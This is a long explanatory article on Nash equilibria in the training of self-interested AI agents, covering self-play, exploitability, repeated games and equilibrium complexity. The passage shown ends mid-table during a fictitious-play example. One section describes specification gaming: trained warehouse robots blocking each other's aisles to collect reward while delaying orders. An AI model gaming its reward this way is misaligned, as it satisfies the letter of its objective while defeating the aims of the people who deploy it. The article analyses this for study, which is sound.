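# Nash Equilibrium and the Training of Self-Interested AI Agents

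## Games, equilibria and self-play: the basic ideas

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash defined it in 1950, and it has become economists' usual tool for analyzing situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers often train agents together, or train one agent against copies of itself, and reward each agent for its own result. The equilibria of the game are then the natural candidates for where training ends. This kind of training has produced programs that play Go, chess, poker and some video games better than human experts.

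In such a set-up, "self-interested" describes how each agent is rewarded. The reward depends on the agent's own result, with no extra term for the other agents' welfare or for what the developer hoped to see. The word does not describe the trained agent's goals, if it has any.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Economists call the payoff a utility, and machine-learning researchers call it a reward. The theory assumes that each player maximises its own payoff.

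A strategy is a rule for choosing actions in every situation a player might meet. A trained agent's strategy is called its "policy". A pure strategy fixes one action for each situation. With a mixed strategy, the player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, as a tax inspector does when picking whom to audit at random, and the payoff is an average over many plays. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' given strategies.

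Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, contrasted his theory, in which each participant acts independently, with an older one in which players form coalitions and an umpire enforces the terms. Later economists emphasized enforcement. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes cooperative games as those in which players can make agreements that a court or another outside party will enforce. Players in a non-cooperative game cannot, so the only agreements that last are those each party has its own reason to keep. The term "non-cooperative" does not imply hostility, since two agents with identical interests still play a non-cooperative game if nothing binds them. A developer who adds a penalty for broken promises changes the payoffs, but the game remains non-cooperative.

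### Nash equilibrium, exact and approximate

The first definition fits in a few lines. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, said that one set of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in it earns its player the most obtainable against the others' strategies in the set it counters. An equilibrium point is a set of strategies that counters itself. Write s for a set of strategies, sᵢ for player i's part of it, s₋ᵢ for everybody else's part, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if

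uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ.

To check whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to test whether any player could gain by switching alone to a pure strategy. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it mixes, so it can't beat the best pure strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies.

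The inequality tests only whether one player could gain by changing strategy alone. It does not rule out gains from two players moving together, guarantee that the outcome is good for anybody, or specify how the players would get there. Under Holt and Roth's "announcement test", strategies are in equilibrium if nobody would want to reconsider after all players announced theirs at once. Holt and Roth also list several interpretations of the concept, including advice that is sound for every player if all follow it, an agreement that enforces itself, and a possible resting point of a process in which players keep adjusting to one another in search of better results. The last interpretation is the one that applies to training, and it does not assume that the players are rational.

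Trained policies rarely satisfy the inequality exactly, so researchers often use a looser condition. In an approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. The bound applies only to that gain. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the strategies in an approximate equilibrium can be far from those in every exact one, and that its payoffs can differ from every exact equilibrium's payoffs by much more than ε.

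Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium. It is the average, across players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies, and it is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Some researchers instead report the sum of these gains, called NashConv. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) divides that sum by the number of players to get exploitability, so in two-player games NashConv is twice as large. Because exploitability is an average, Fan and Farina (2026) note in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that with n players and an exploitability of ε, a single player might still gain as much as n times ε.

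### Three small games

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because a player who loses or ties could win by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third. Every action earns zero on average against that mixture, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

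A policy that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins against rock (½ × 1), draws against paper and loses to scissors (¼ × −1), for an average of 0.25 a round. Paper is the best response, since always playing rock would earn 0 and always playing scissors would earn −0.25. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, and the exploitability is 0.25. If one uses it and the other plays the even mixture, only the second player could gain by switching, and the exploitability is 0.125. These two players draw on average, so someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the rock-heavy policy was as good as the equilibrium one.

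The prisoner's dilemma began in January 1950, when the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation to show that Nash's equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, saw their numbers on a blackboard and supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Garrido-Merchán uses these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
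|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defection is the best response either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 3. Each player could gain 2 by defecting alone from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is unstable, with an exploitability of 2. Holt and Roth report that people in experiments nonetheless often cooperate to some degree.

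In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here the best response is to do whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag two thirds of the time. Both hunters do better when both hunt stag, but stag has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter thinks the chance of the other joining in is above two thirds. At even odds, stag yields 2.5 on average, while hare yields a certain 3. Exploitability is zero at both the stag and hare equilibria, so it can't be used to tell the better one from the worse.

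### Kinds of game

In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so with two players, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff. General-sum games place no restriction on payoffs, so interests may partly conflict and partly agree, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Garrido-Merchán calls the choice among these reward structures the most consequential line in the specification of a training environment. That seems right, because the strongest theorems hold for two-player zero-sum games, but most situations with separately owned agents, including markets, are general-sum.

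Games can also be one-shot or repeated. Players of a one-shot game act once, while players of a repeated game can react to what happened in earlier rounds, which can create equilibria that the single round lacks. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma each cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a payoff one round later counts for γ times as much as a payoff now. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting is worth 5 at once plus 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as γ is at least ½. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5; at γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium at any value of γ. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported rate of cooperation may reflect the discount factor in a configuration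 file, or whether the policy has any memory, more than the learning algorithm.

A multi-step game, called a Markov game or stochastic game, adds a state that changes with the players' actions, such as a board position or the positions of cars on a road. At each step, every agent acts and receives a reward, and the game moves to a new state. If all the other agents' policies stay fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and the best solution is a best response to those policies. Testers can therefore freeze a trained agent, train a new one against it, and measure how much the new agent wins. Training may not find the best response, so the measured gain is a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could gain.

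The last distinction concerns what players know. In Go both players see the whole board, but in Texas Hold'em poker neither sees the other's private cards, which makes it a game of hidden (or "imperfect") information. A policy can then depend only on what the player observes, so it must be the same in all states that look identical to that player. Game theorists call such a group of states an "information set". Simultaneous moves have a similar effect, since neither player knows the other's choice. Fan and Farina illustrate this with a coin-matching game. If the second player sees the first player's coin, it has a single correct reply; if it does not, its equilibrium policy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Randomness in a single-agent problem is mostly a way of exploring and fades as training goes on, but in a game with hidden information it is often part of the solution.

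### One round of self-play

Self-play means training an agent by having it play against current or past copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, fit the many variants into one scheme built around a pool of policies. A round in the common version, which adjusts the policy by small steps, goes roughly like this:

1. The current policy plays a batch of games against an opponent from the pool. In the simplest variant the opponent is the latest copy of the policy itself.
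2. The game returns a reward to each side. From these rewards the algorithm estimates, for each action taken, how much better or worse it did than the policy's average in that situation.
3. The algorithm changes the weights of the neural network slightly, so that actions that did better than average become more likely and the rest less likely.
4. After one such update or many, the new policy joins the pool. The developer's program evaluates it against the other members and decides which opponents to draw next.

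Rock-paper-scissors shows why this can be difficult. When the rock-heavy policy plays its own copy, paper earns 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so the update shifts probability towards paper. If the policy reaches half paper and a quarter each of the others, its copy has changed in the same way. Scissors is now the action that earns 0.25, and what the policy learned from the earlier games no longer applies. The policy's average score against its copy is exactly zero throughout, and the flat score curve can be mistaken for a sign that training has finished.

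An agent can correctly treat the others as part of its environment while their behavior is fixed, but when several agents learn at once, that behavior keeps changing. The reward for a given action changes with it, and games stored an hour ago record play against policies the opponents no longer use.

Shared interests do not remove the problem. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents receive the same reward: 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. They lose 20 if one picks A and the other B, and any other mismatch gives 0. While a partner is still trying actions at random, A earns −3.33 on average, B −4.67 and C 1.33. Both learners therefore drift to C, a Nash equilibrium that gives them 4, although a single controller choosing for both would solve the problem at once.

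In results about learning, a player's regret is the difference between what the best single fixed action would have earned over past rounds and what the player actually earned. If an opponent has played rock five times, paper twice and scissors three times, the best fixed action was paper, which would have earned 5 − 3 = 2, so a player who broke even has a regret of 2.

Learning rules that keep regret low lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. It is a joint distribution over the players' actions, possibly correlated, from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Suppose two stag hunters follow the same coin toss, hunting stag on heads and hare on tails. Each earns 3.5 on average. A hunter who committed to stag would average 2.5, and one who committed to hare would earn 3, so neither gains by committing. Every Nash equilibrium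 is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the coin-toss arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium because the hunters do not randomise independently.

A theorem may apply to average play, the mean of all the strategies used during training, or to last play, the strategy held when training stops. The difference matters because developers usually deploy the last policy. If a learner plays only rock, then only paper, then only scissors, spending equally long on each, its average is the equilibrium, but its final policy loses every round to rock. Regularisation can steady the last policy by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the policy random or close to a reference policy.

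### What the designer wants, what the agent earns, what the policy does

So far we have taken the payoffs as given, but in training somebody chooses them. Suppose a company wants its warehouse robots to get all orders out on time, and rewards each robot for the parcels that robot delivers. Getting orders out on time is the designer's objective, and the credit for each robot's deliveries is the reward. The robots' behaviour after training is distinct from both. They might learn to block each other's aisles, which earns reward but delays orders. Or they might learn to head for the corner where parcels lay during training, and keep doing so in a new building where it earns nothing.

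*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws the same distinction for machine learning in general. It separates the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective specified so that the system can learn the task, and what the system actually does. Even with one agent, the reward often differs from what the designer wants. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the name "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies homework to get the marks. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, one source of the gap is that people mix their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward, so that a means gets rewarded as an end. Having several agents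 adds another source, because each reward can look sensible by itself while the equilibrium of the game the rewards jointly define is bad for the designer.

Game theory starts from players who maximise their utility, so it pays less attention to the gap between the reward and the trained behaviour. For a trained network, utility maximisation is a modelling assumption. The update step makes rewarded actions more likely in the situations that came up during training. It may stop well short of the maximum, and it doesn't require the network to represent the reward or care about it. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of an agent rewarded for eating pizza. A true "reward optimizer" would reliably prefer getting the reward without the pizza to getting the pizza without the reward, and the essay argues that ordinary training does not produce agents that primarily value reward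 in this way. Its argument covers model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards. Much of self-play uses these algorithms, but the argument does not extend to systems that plan ahead with an explicit estimate of their reward.

Economists have had the same difficulty with people. Holt and Roth note that participants in small-group bargaining experiments often care as much about fairness as about their own payoffs, so they are not quite maximising the sums the experimenter set.

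The assumption that trained agents pursue their rewards matters more for some claims than for others. One can test whether a pair of trained policies forms an approximate equilibrium of the game their rewards define by measuring what a best response would earn, without assuming anything about what the networks pursue. Predicting that training will end at an equilibrium depends more on the assumption, because the updates must find the profitable deviations that exist. Predicting from the payoffs alone what trained agents will do in a situation that never came up in training depends on it almost entirely.

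## What is proved about equilibria: existence, guarantees and the cost of finding one

### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash published two proofs that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium. The one from 1951 is easier to follow, because it starts from an explicit rule for revising strategies. Take any set of mixed strategies. For each player, compare what each action would earn against the others' current strategies with what the player's own mixture earns. Let g(a) be the amount by which action a beats the mixture, or zero if it does not, and let G be the sum of these amounts over all the player's actions. The rule replaces the probability p(a) of each action by

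p′(a) = (p(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G).

Actions that do better than the mixture gain probability, and dividing by 1 + G keeps the total at one.

Small changes in the strategies produce small changes in the rule's output, so the rule is a continuous map. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The mixed strategies of a finite game form such a region, so the rule leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged.

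Any set of mixtures that the rule leaves unchanged must be an equilibrium. A mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions it uses, so at least one of those actions earns no more than the mixture. For that action g(a) is zero, and the rule turns p(a) into p(a)/(1 + G). Since p(a) is positive and did not change, G must be zero, so no action beats the mixture. The same argument applies to every player, so nobody gains by switching. Conversely, at an equilibrium every g(a) is zero, so the rule changes nothing.

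The proof does not provide a way to reach the equilibrium. For example, suppose the rock-heavy policy from the previous section (half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors) plays a copy of itself. Only paper beats this mixture, by 0.25, so the rule moves both copies to 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Two more steps lead to exactly half paper and a quarter each of rock and scissors. After nine steps the policy is back where it started, and the cycle repeats without settling at one third each. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes the general point that the process at the start of Nash's proof can cycle.

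### What an equilibrium guarantees in a two-player zero-sum game

John von Neumann had already proved a stronger result for two-player zero-sum games in 1928. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when it uses strategy x and the second player uses y; the second player gets −u(x, y). The minimax theorem states that

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

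The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee if its opponent knows its strategy and replies as harmfully as possible. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Both sides equal v, the value of the game.

Nash's theorem gives a short proof of the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games. Let (x\*, y\*) be an equilibrium, and let v be the first player's payoff in it. The first player can't gain by switching strategies, so it gets at most v against y\*. The second player can't gain by switching either, and its gains are the first player's losses, so the first player gets at least v by playing x\*. Therefore the most the first player can guarantee itself and the least the second player can hold it to are both v.

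This guarantee makes an equilibrium a good training target in these games. A developer who deploys x\* gets an average result of at least v without needing to know who the opponent will be, whether it is rational, or whether it has studied the policy for months. If the players draw lots for who starts, the value is zero by symmetry, so an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

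A similar guarantee holds for policies that are only close to equilibrium. If the pair (x, y) has exploitability e, the two players' possible gains add up to 2e, and that sum equals the gap between what a best response earns against y and what x earns against its worst opponent. Since a best response to y earns at least v, x averages at least v − 2e against any opponent. Measured exploitability is informative in a two-player zero-sum game because it bounds the damage that any opponent could do, including opponents nobody has thought of. The bound holds only if the exploitability was measured with true best responses.

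Equilibria of these games are also interchangeable. If (x\*, y\*) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, x\* earns at least v against any strategy, and y′ holds any opponent to at most v. The pair (x\*, y′) therefore earns exactly v and is also an equilibrium. Two laboratories could separately train Go programs that reach different equilibrium policies, and neither program would do worse because the other had learned a different equilibrium.

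The guarantee is only a lower bound on the payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture earns an average of 0 a round against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper earns 1. A policy designed to exploit weak opponents will usually be less protected against strong ones.

### How the guarantees fail in other games

Suppose that in the stag hunt of the previous section, one hunter follows the stag equilibrium and the other follows the hare equilibrium. The stag hunter earns 1 and the hare hunter earns 3. The stag hunter does worse than in either equilibrium, although each hunter correctly plays its part in one of them. Hunting stag belongs to the better equilibrium but guarantees a payoff of only 1, while hunting hare guarantees 3.

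Game theorists have proposed several criteria for "equilibrium selection", the question of which equilibrium players will end up in. Two popular criteria disagree in the stag hunt. Stag is "payoff-dominant" because both hunters prefer that equilibrium, while hare is "risk-dominant" because it is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. Biggar and colleagues regard the multiplicity of equilibria as one of the two main computational objections to Nash equilibrium, alongside the difficulty of finding one, and see no principled remedy that is feasible to compute. In practice, separately trained agents can learn incompatible equilibria. If one company's delivery robots have learned to pass on the left and another's on the right, each fleet can have an exploitability of zero when tested only with its own robots, but the two fleets will still block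 each other on a shared pavement.

The safety guarantee no longer holds with a third player, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose players X, Y and Z each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two gives 1 point to each of them. If all three toss fair coins, each averages 0 whatever it does, so this is an equilibrium. If X and Y both switch to always playing heads while Z keeps tossing its coin, Z differs from them half the time and loses 2 points when it does. Its average drops to −1, while X and Y average 0.5 each. If only X had switched, Z's average would have stayed at 0. The equilibrium condition doesn't rule out the joint switch because it only covers changes made by one player alone.

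Z could respond by playing heads too. But if X and Y choose their common side with a coin that Z can't see, Z loses 1 a round on average, whatever it does. The most Z can guarantee itself is therefore −1 a round, below its equilibrium payoff of 0. Six-player poker is also zero-sum, and there too no theorem guarantees that an equilibrium strategy will protect a player against several opponents at once.

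### The folk theorem: repeated play and too many equilibria

A game can have many more equilibria when it is repeated. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes the average payoffs that these equilibria can produce. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to when it replies as well as it can. Suppose that a game is repeated without a known end, and that the players could together produce a combination of average payoffs that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces that combination.

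In the proof, the players follow a fixed pattern of actions that produces the desired average payoffs. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff from then on. A patient player loses more from this punishment than it gains in the round when it departs.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minmax payoff is 1, because a player who always faces defection can do no better than defect. The theorem covers permanent cooperation, which gives each player 3 per round, but it also covers lopsided arrangements. For example, player 1 can defect in every second round while player 2 always cooperates, with any departure punished by permanent mutual defection. Player 1 then averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. At γ = 0.9, starting from a round in which both cooperate, player 2 gets a discounted total of about 15.8 by following this pattern. Defecting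 would give it 5 now and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 14, so it keeps cooperating even though player 1 exploits it half the time. At γ = 0.8, player 2 would defect, because following the pattern gives it 8.3 and defecting gives it 9.

This makes prediction much harder. Forecasting that training will end at an equilibrium is informative for rock-paper-scissors, but it rules out very little for a long-running interaction between agents that remember the past, because nearly every outcome better than the punishment is an equilibrium of some kind. A useful forecast has to specify which equilibrium, and that depends on things outside the payoff table, such as the agents' initial policies and how much history they can see.

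The theorem has limits that matter for training. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds cannot punish each other for deviating. If both players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they defect in it whatever happened before. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore earns them nothing later, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In two-player zero-sum games the theorem adds no new equilibrium payoffs, because one player can get more than their guaranteed payoff only if the other gets less than theirs.

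### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Computer scientists count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Two-player zero-sum games are tractable by this standard. The first player chooses a probability p(a) for each action a to maximize a number w, on the condition that the mixture earns at least w on average against each of the opponent's actions. All the conditions are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard methods can solve in polynomial time. For rock-paper-scissors, the program has four unknowns and three main inequalities, and its solution gives each action probability one third, with w = 0.

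But the input can be very large. In a game with several moves, each row of the payoff table represents a complete plan of play, so even a player who faces only 20 situations with two options in each has over a million pure strategies. More compact linear programs grow with the size of the game tree instead, but the trees of Go and full-scale poker are still far too big. Developers therefore approximate equilibria with learning rules.

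General two-player games are harder even when the payoff table is small. A linear program can find the equilibrium probabilities if we know which actions each player uses with positive probability in an equilibrium. But a player with N actions has about 2ᴺ possible sets of such actions, and no known method avoids a roughly exponential search in the worst case.

The question "does this game have an equilibrium?" always has the answer yes, so NP-complete, the usual label for hard yes-or-no questions, does not fit the problem of finding one. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class called PPAD for problems of this type. Its model problem, End-of-Line, has 2ⁿ numbered rooms, each with at most one door in and at most one door out. Two short programs compute, for any room, which room comes next and which came before. Room 0 has a door out but none in. The task is to find another room with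 exactly one door. Such a room must exist, because the path from room 0 can't go on forever, and it can't loop back without giving room 0 a door in or another room a second one. But the path may run through most of the rooms, and with n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ of them.

PPAD consists of the problems that translate efficiently into End-of-Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also translates efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players in the same year. Most theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

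Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder than finding any equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a given payoff. Biggar and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium inside a given flat slice of the strategy space takes polynomial time if the slice has a fixed number of dimensions, but is NP-hard if the number of dimensions grows as a power of the game's size.

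Finding an equilibrium can still be hard in zero-sum games between teams. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) translates PPAD-hard problems into games between two teams of two, in which one team's gain is the other's loss but each player randomises independently. By contrast, when all players receive the same reward, the cell of the payoff table with the highest reward is an equilibrium, and finding it takes one pass through the table.

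A training procedure is an algorithm, so these results apply to it too, even if real players reach equilibrium eventually, as economists have often replied. If a single efficient procedure reached equilibrium in every two-player game within a polynomial number of steps, it would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Training could still succeed in many particular games, since the theorem concerns the worst case and the hard games in the proofs are artificial. I would not rely too heavily on this, however. Adding random noise makes the hard cases of many other problems easy, but theorists have proved, under similar assumptions, that adding it to the payoffs does not do so here.

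### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

With three or more players, it may be impossible to write down an exact equilibrium. Nash's 1951 paper contains a small three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. Trained policies are approximate in any case, so the useful question is how close to an equilibrium one can get with a reasonable amount of computation. The results below scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so every strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium when ε is 1.

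For two players, an ε of one half is easy to reach. Let i be any row for the first player, j the second player's best response to i, and k the first player's best response to j. The first player mixes i and k evenly, and the second plays j. Each player is making a best response at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching strategy. Lower values took much more work. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393, later work reached one third, and the best polynomial-time guarantee is now about 0.3095. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits that result to Li and Li. The guarantee is still loose. In a game where a win counts 1 and a loss 0, a player might still be able to raise its chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

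Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with N actions per player has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes over only about (log N)/ε² actions. For any fixed ε, an algorithm can find such an equilibrium by trying all such mixtures, in roughly N^((log N)/ε²) steps. This running time is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. The method is still impractical, because with 1,000 actions and an ε of 0.1 the exponent is about 690.

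Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed ε above zero, essentially nothing faster is possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD (PPAD-ETH) holds. This hypothesis states that solving End-of-Line takes about 2ⁿ steps, where n is now the combined length of the two programs and the exponent may be smaller by logarithmic factors. It would follow that no polynomial-time method can reach every fixed accuracy, but whether one can reach values of ε between Rubinstein's small constant and 0.3095 remains open for two players.

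*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the lower bound to an ε that shrinks as the game grows, assuming PPAD-ETH and a second conjecture, PCP-for-PPAD. Under these assumptions, the 1/ε² in the exponent is essentially unavoidable, so halving the error roughly quadruples the exponent.

In games with k players, known polynomial-time methods guarantee an ε of 1 − 1/k or somewhat better, which approaches the meaningless value of 1 as k grows. In October 2026 Deng and colleagues showed that, under PPAD-ETH, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant ε below 1 for every number of players. For every ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

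Their proof converts a game G that is hard to solve accurately into a larger game H that is hard to solve even crudely. Each player of H submits a list of t entries, each naming one action for every player of G. The payoff rule then filters the lists in t rounds. Each round scores that round's entries by how well their actions would do in G against the mixture of everyone's entries, then reduces the weight of lists with low-scoring entries until a fixed fraction q of the round's starting weight remains. A player earns 1 if its list never loses weight and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most qᵗ, which is close to zero. If no round contained an approximate equilibrium of G, a list of top-scoring entries would almost certainly keep its full weight, and every player could gain nearly 1 by switching to it. So even a very crude equilibrium of H must contain an accurate one of G. The result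 also covers a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a fixed fraction of the players may be far from their best responses.

### What the proofs of October 2026 change

The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a different problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The hypothesis, now known to be false, was that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that both algorithms reduce the exponent from n to about n(log log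 n)/√(log n).

The PPAD-completeness theorems are unaffected because they never relied on ETH. The quasi-polynomial lower bounds do rely on PPAD-ETH, but Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms do not directly contradict it, because its wording already allows for logarithmic savings in the exponent. Without that allowance, PPAD-ETH would also be false. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to End-of-Line, so one can write the search for an answer as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size and apply the new algorithms to it. By the same translation, a 3-SAT algorithm that reduced the exponent to n^0.99 would refute PPAD-ETH even with the allowance. The assumption that no such algorithm exists goes back to Stearns and Hunt in 1990, and Brunner and colleagues propose it as the new foundation for results that used ETH.

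OpenAI's algorithm has not made anything faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

OpenAI's proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, released with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October, matters more for games. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein had posed the conjecture about generalized circuits, which are networks of simple arithmetic and logic gates that may contain feedback loops. Finding values that approximately satisfy every gate was already known to be PPAD-hard. The conjecture was that the problem stays hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail completely. The proof implies that it is hard to find strategies that are nearly best responses for most players,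 even if each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. Developers training a large population of agents therefore can't make the problem easy in the worst case by letting a small fraction of the agents play poorly.

OpenAI proved a strong form of the conjecture, in which the translation from End-of-Line makes the problem only slightly larger. Golowich's lower bound now depends only on PPAD-ETH. Other conditional results now hold unconditionally. One is the theorem in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) that even the weaker coarse correlated equilibrium is hard to find at a fixed accuracy in multi-step games where a single player controls how the state changes.

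Theorists have been slower to drop the condition from their papers. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which studies a market method for assigning goods such as school places, cites OpenAI's proof but still lists the conjecture as a hypothesis. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 42% of the 372 results in the October release have complete Lean proofs.

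The tolerated fraction of failures can't be large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that works whenever more than a fifth of the gates may fail. They also show that when every gate must hold approximately, the problem is PPAD-complete for any fixed error below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for errors of 1/6 or more.

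## What is proved about learning in two-player zero-sum games

A linear program can solve a small two-player zero-sum game, but it needs the whole payoff table. A learning rule works round by round from the results of play, which is closer to how agents are trained. Theorists have proved that several simple learning rules lead to equilibrium in these games. Most of the proofs concern play averaged over the rounds, and getting the last policy to converge takes additional techniques.

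### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest such rule, fictitious play, at the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it. In the modern version, both players update at the same time. Berger (2005) points out that Brown's original used a different updating order.

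Suppose two players follow the rule in rock-paper-scissors. Both open with rock and settle ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they always choose the same action. The last three columns give the total each action would have earned against the opponent's play so far.

| Round | Both play | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
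| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |

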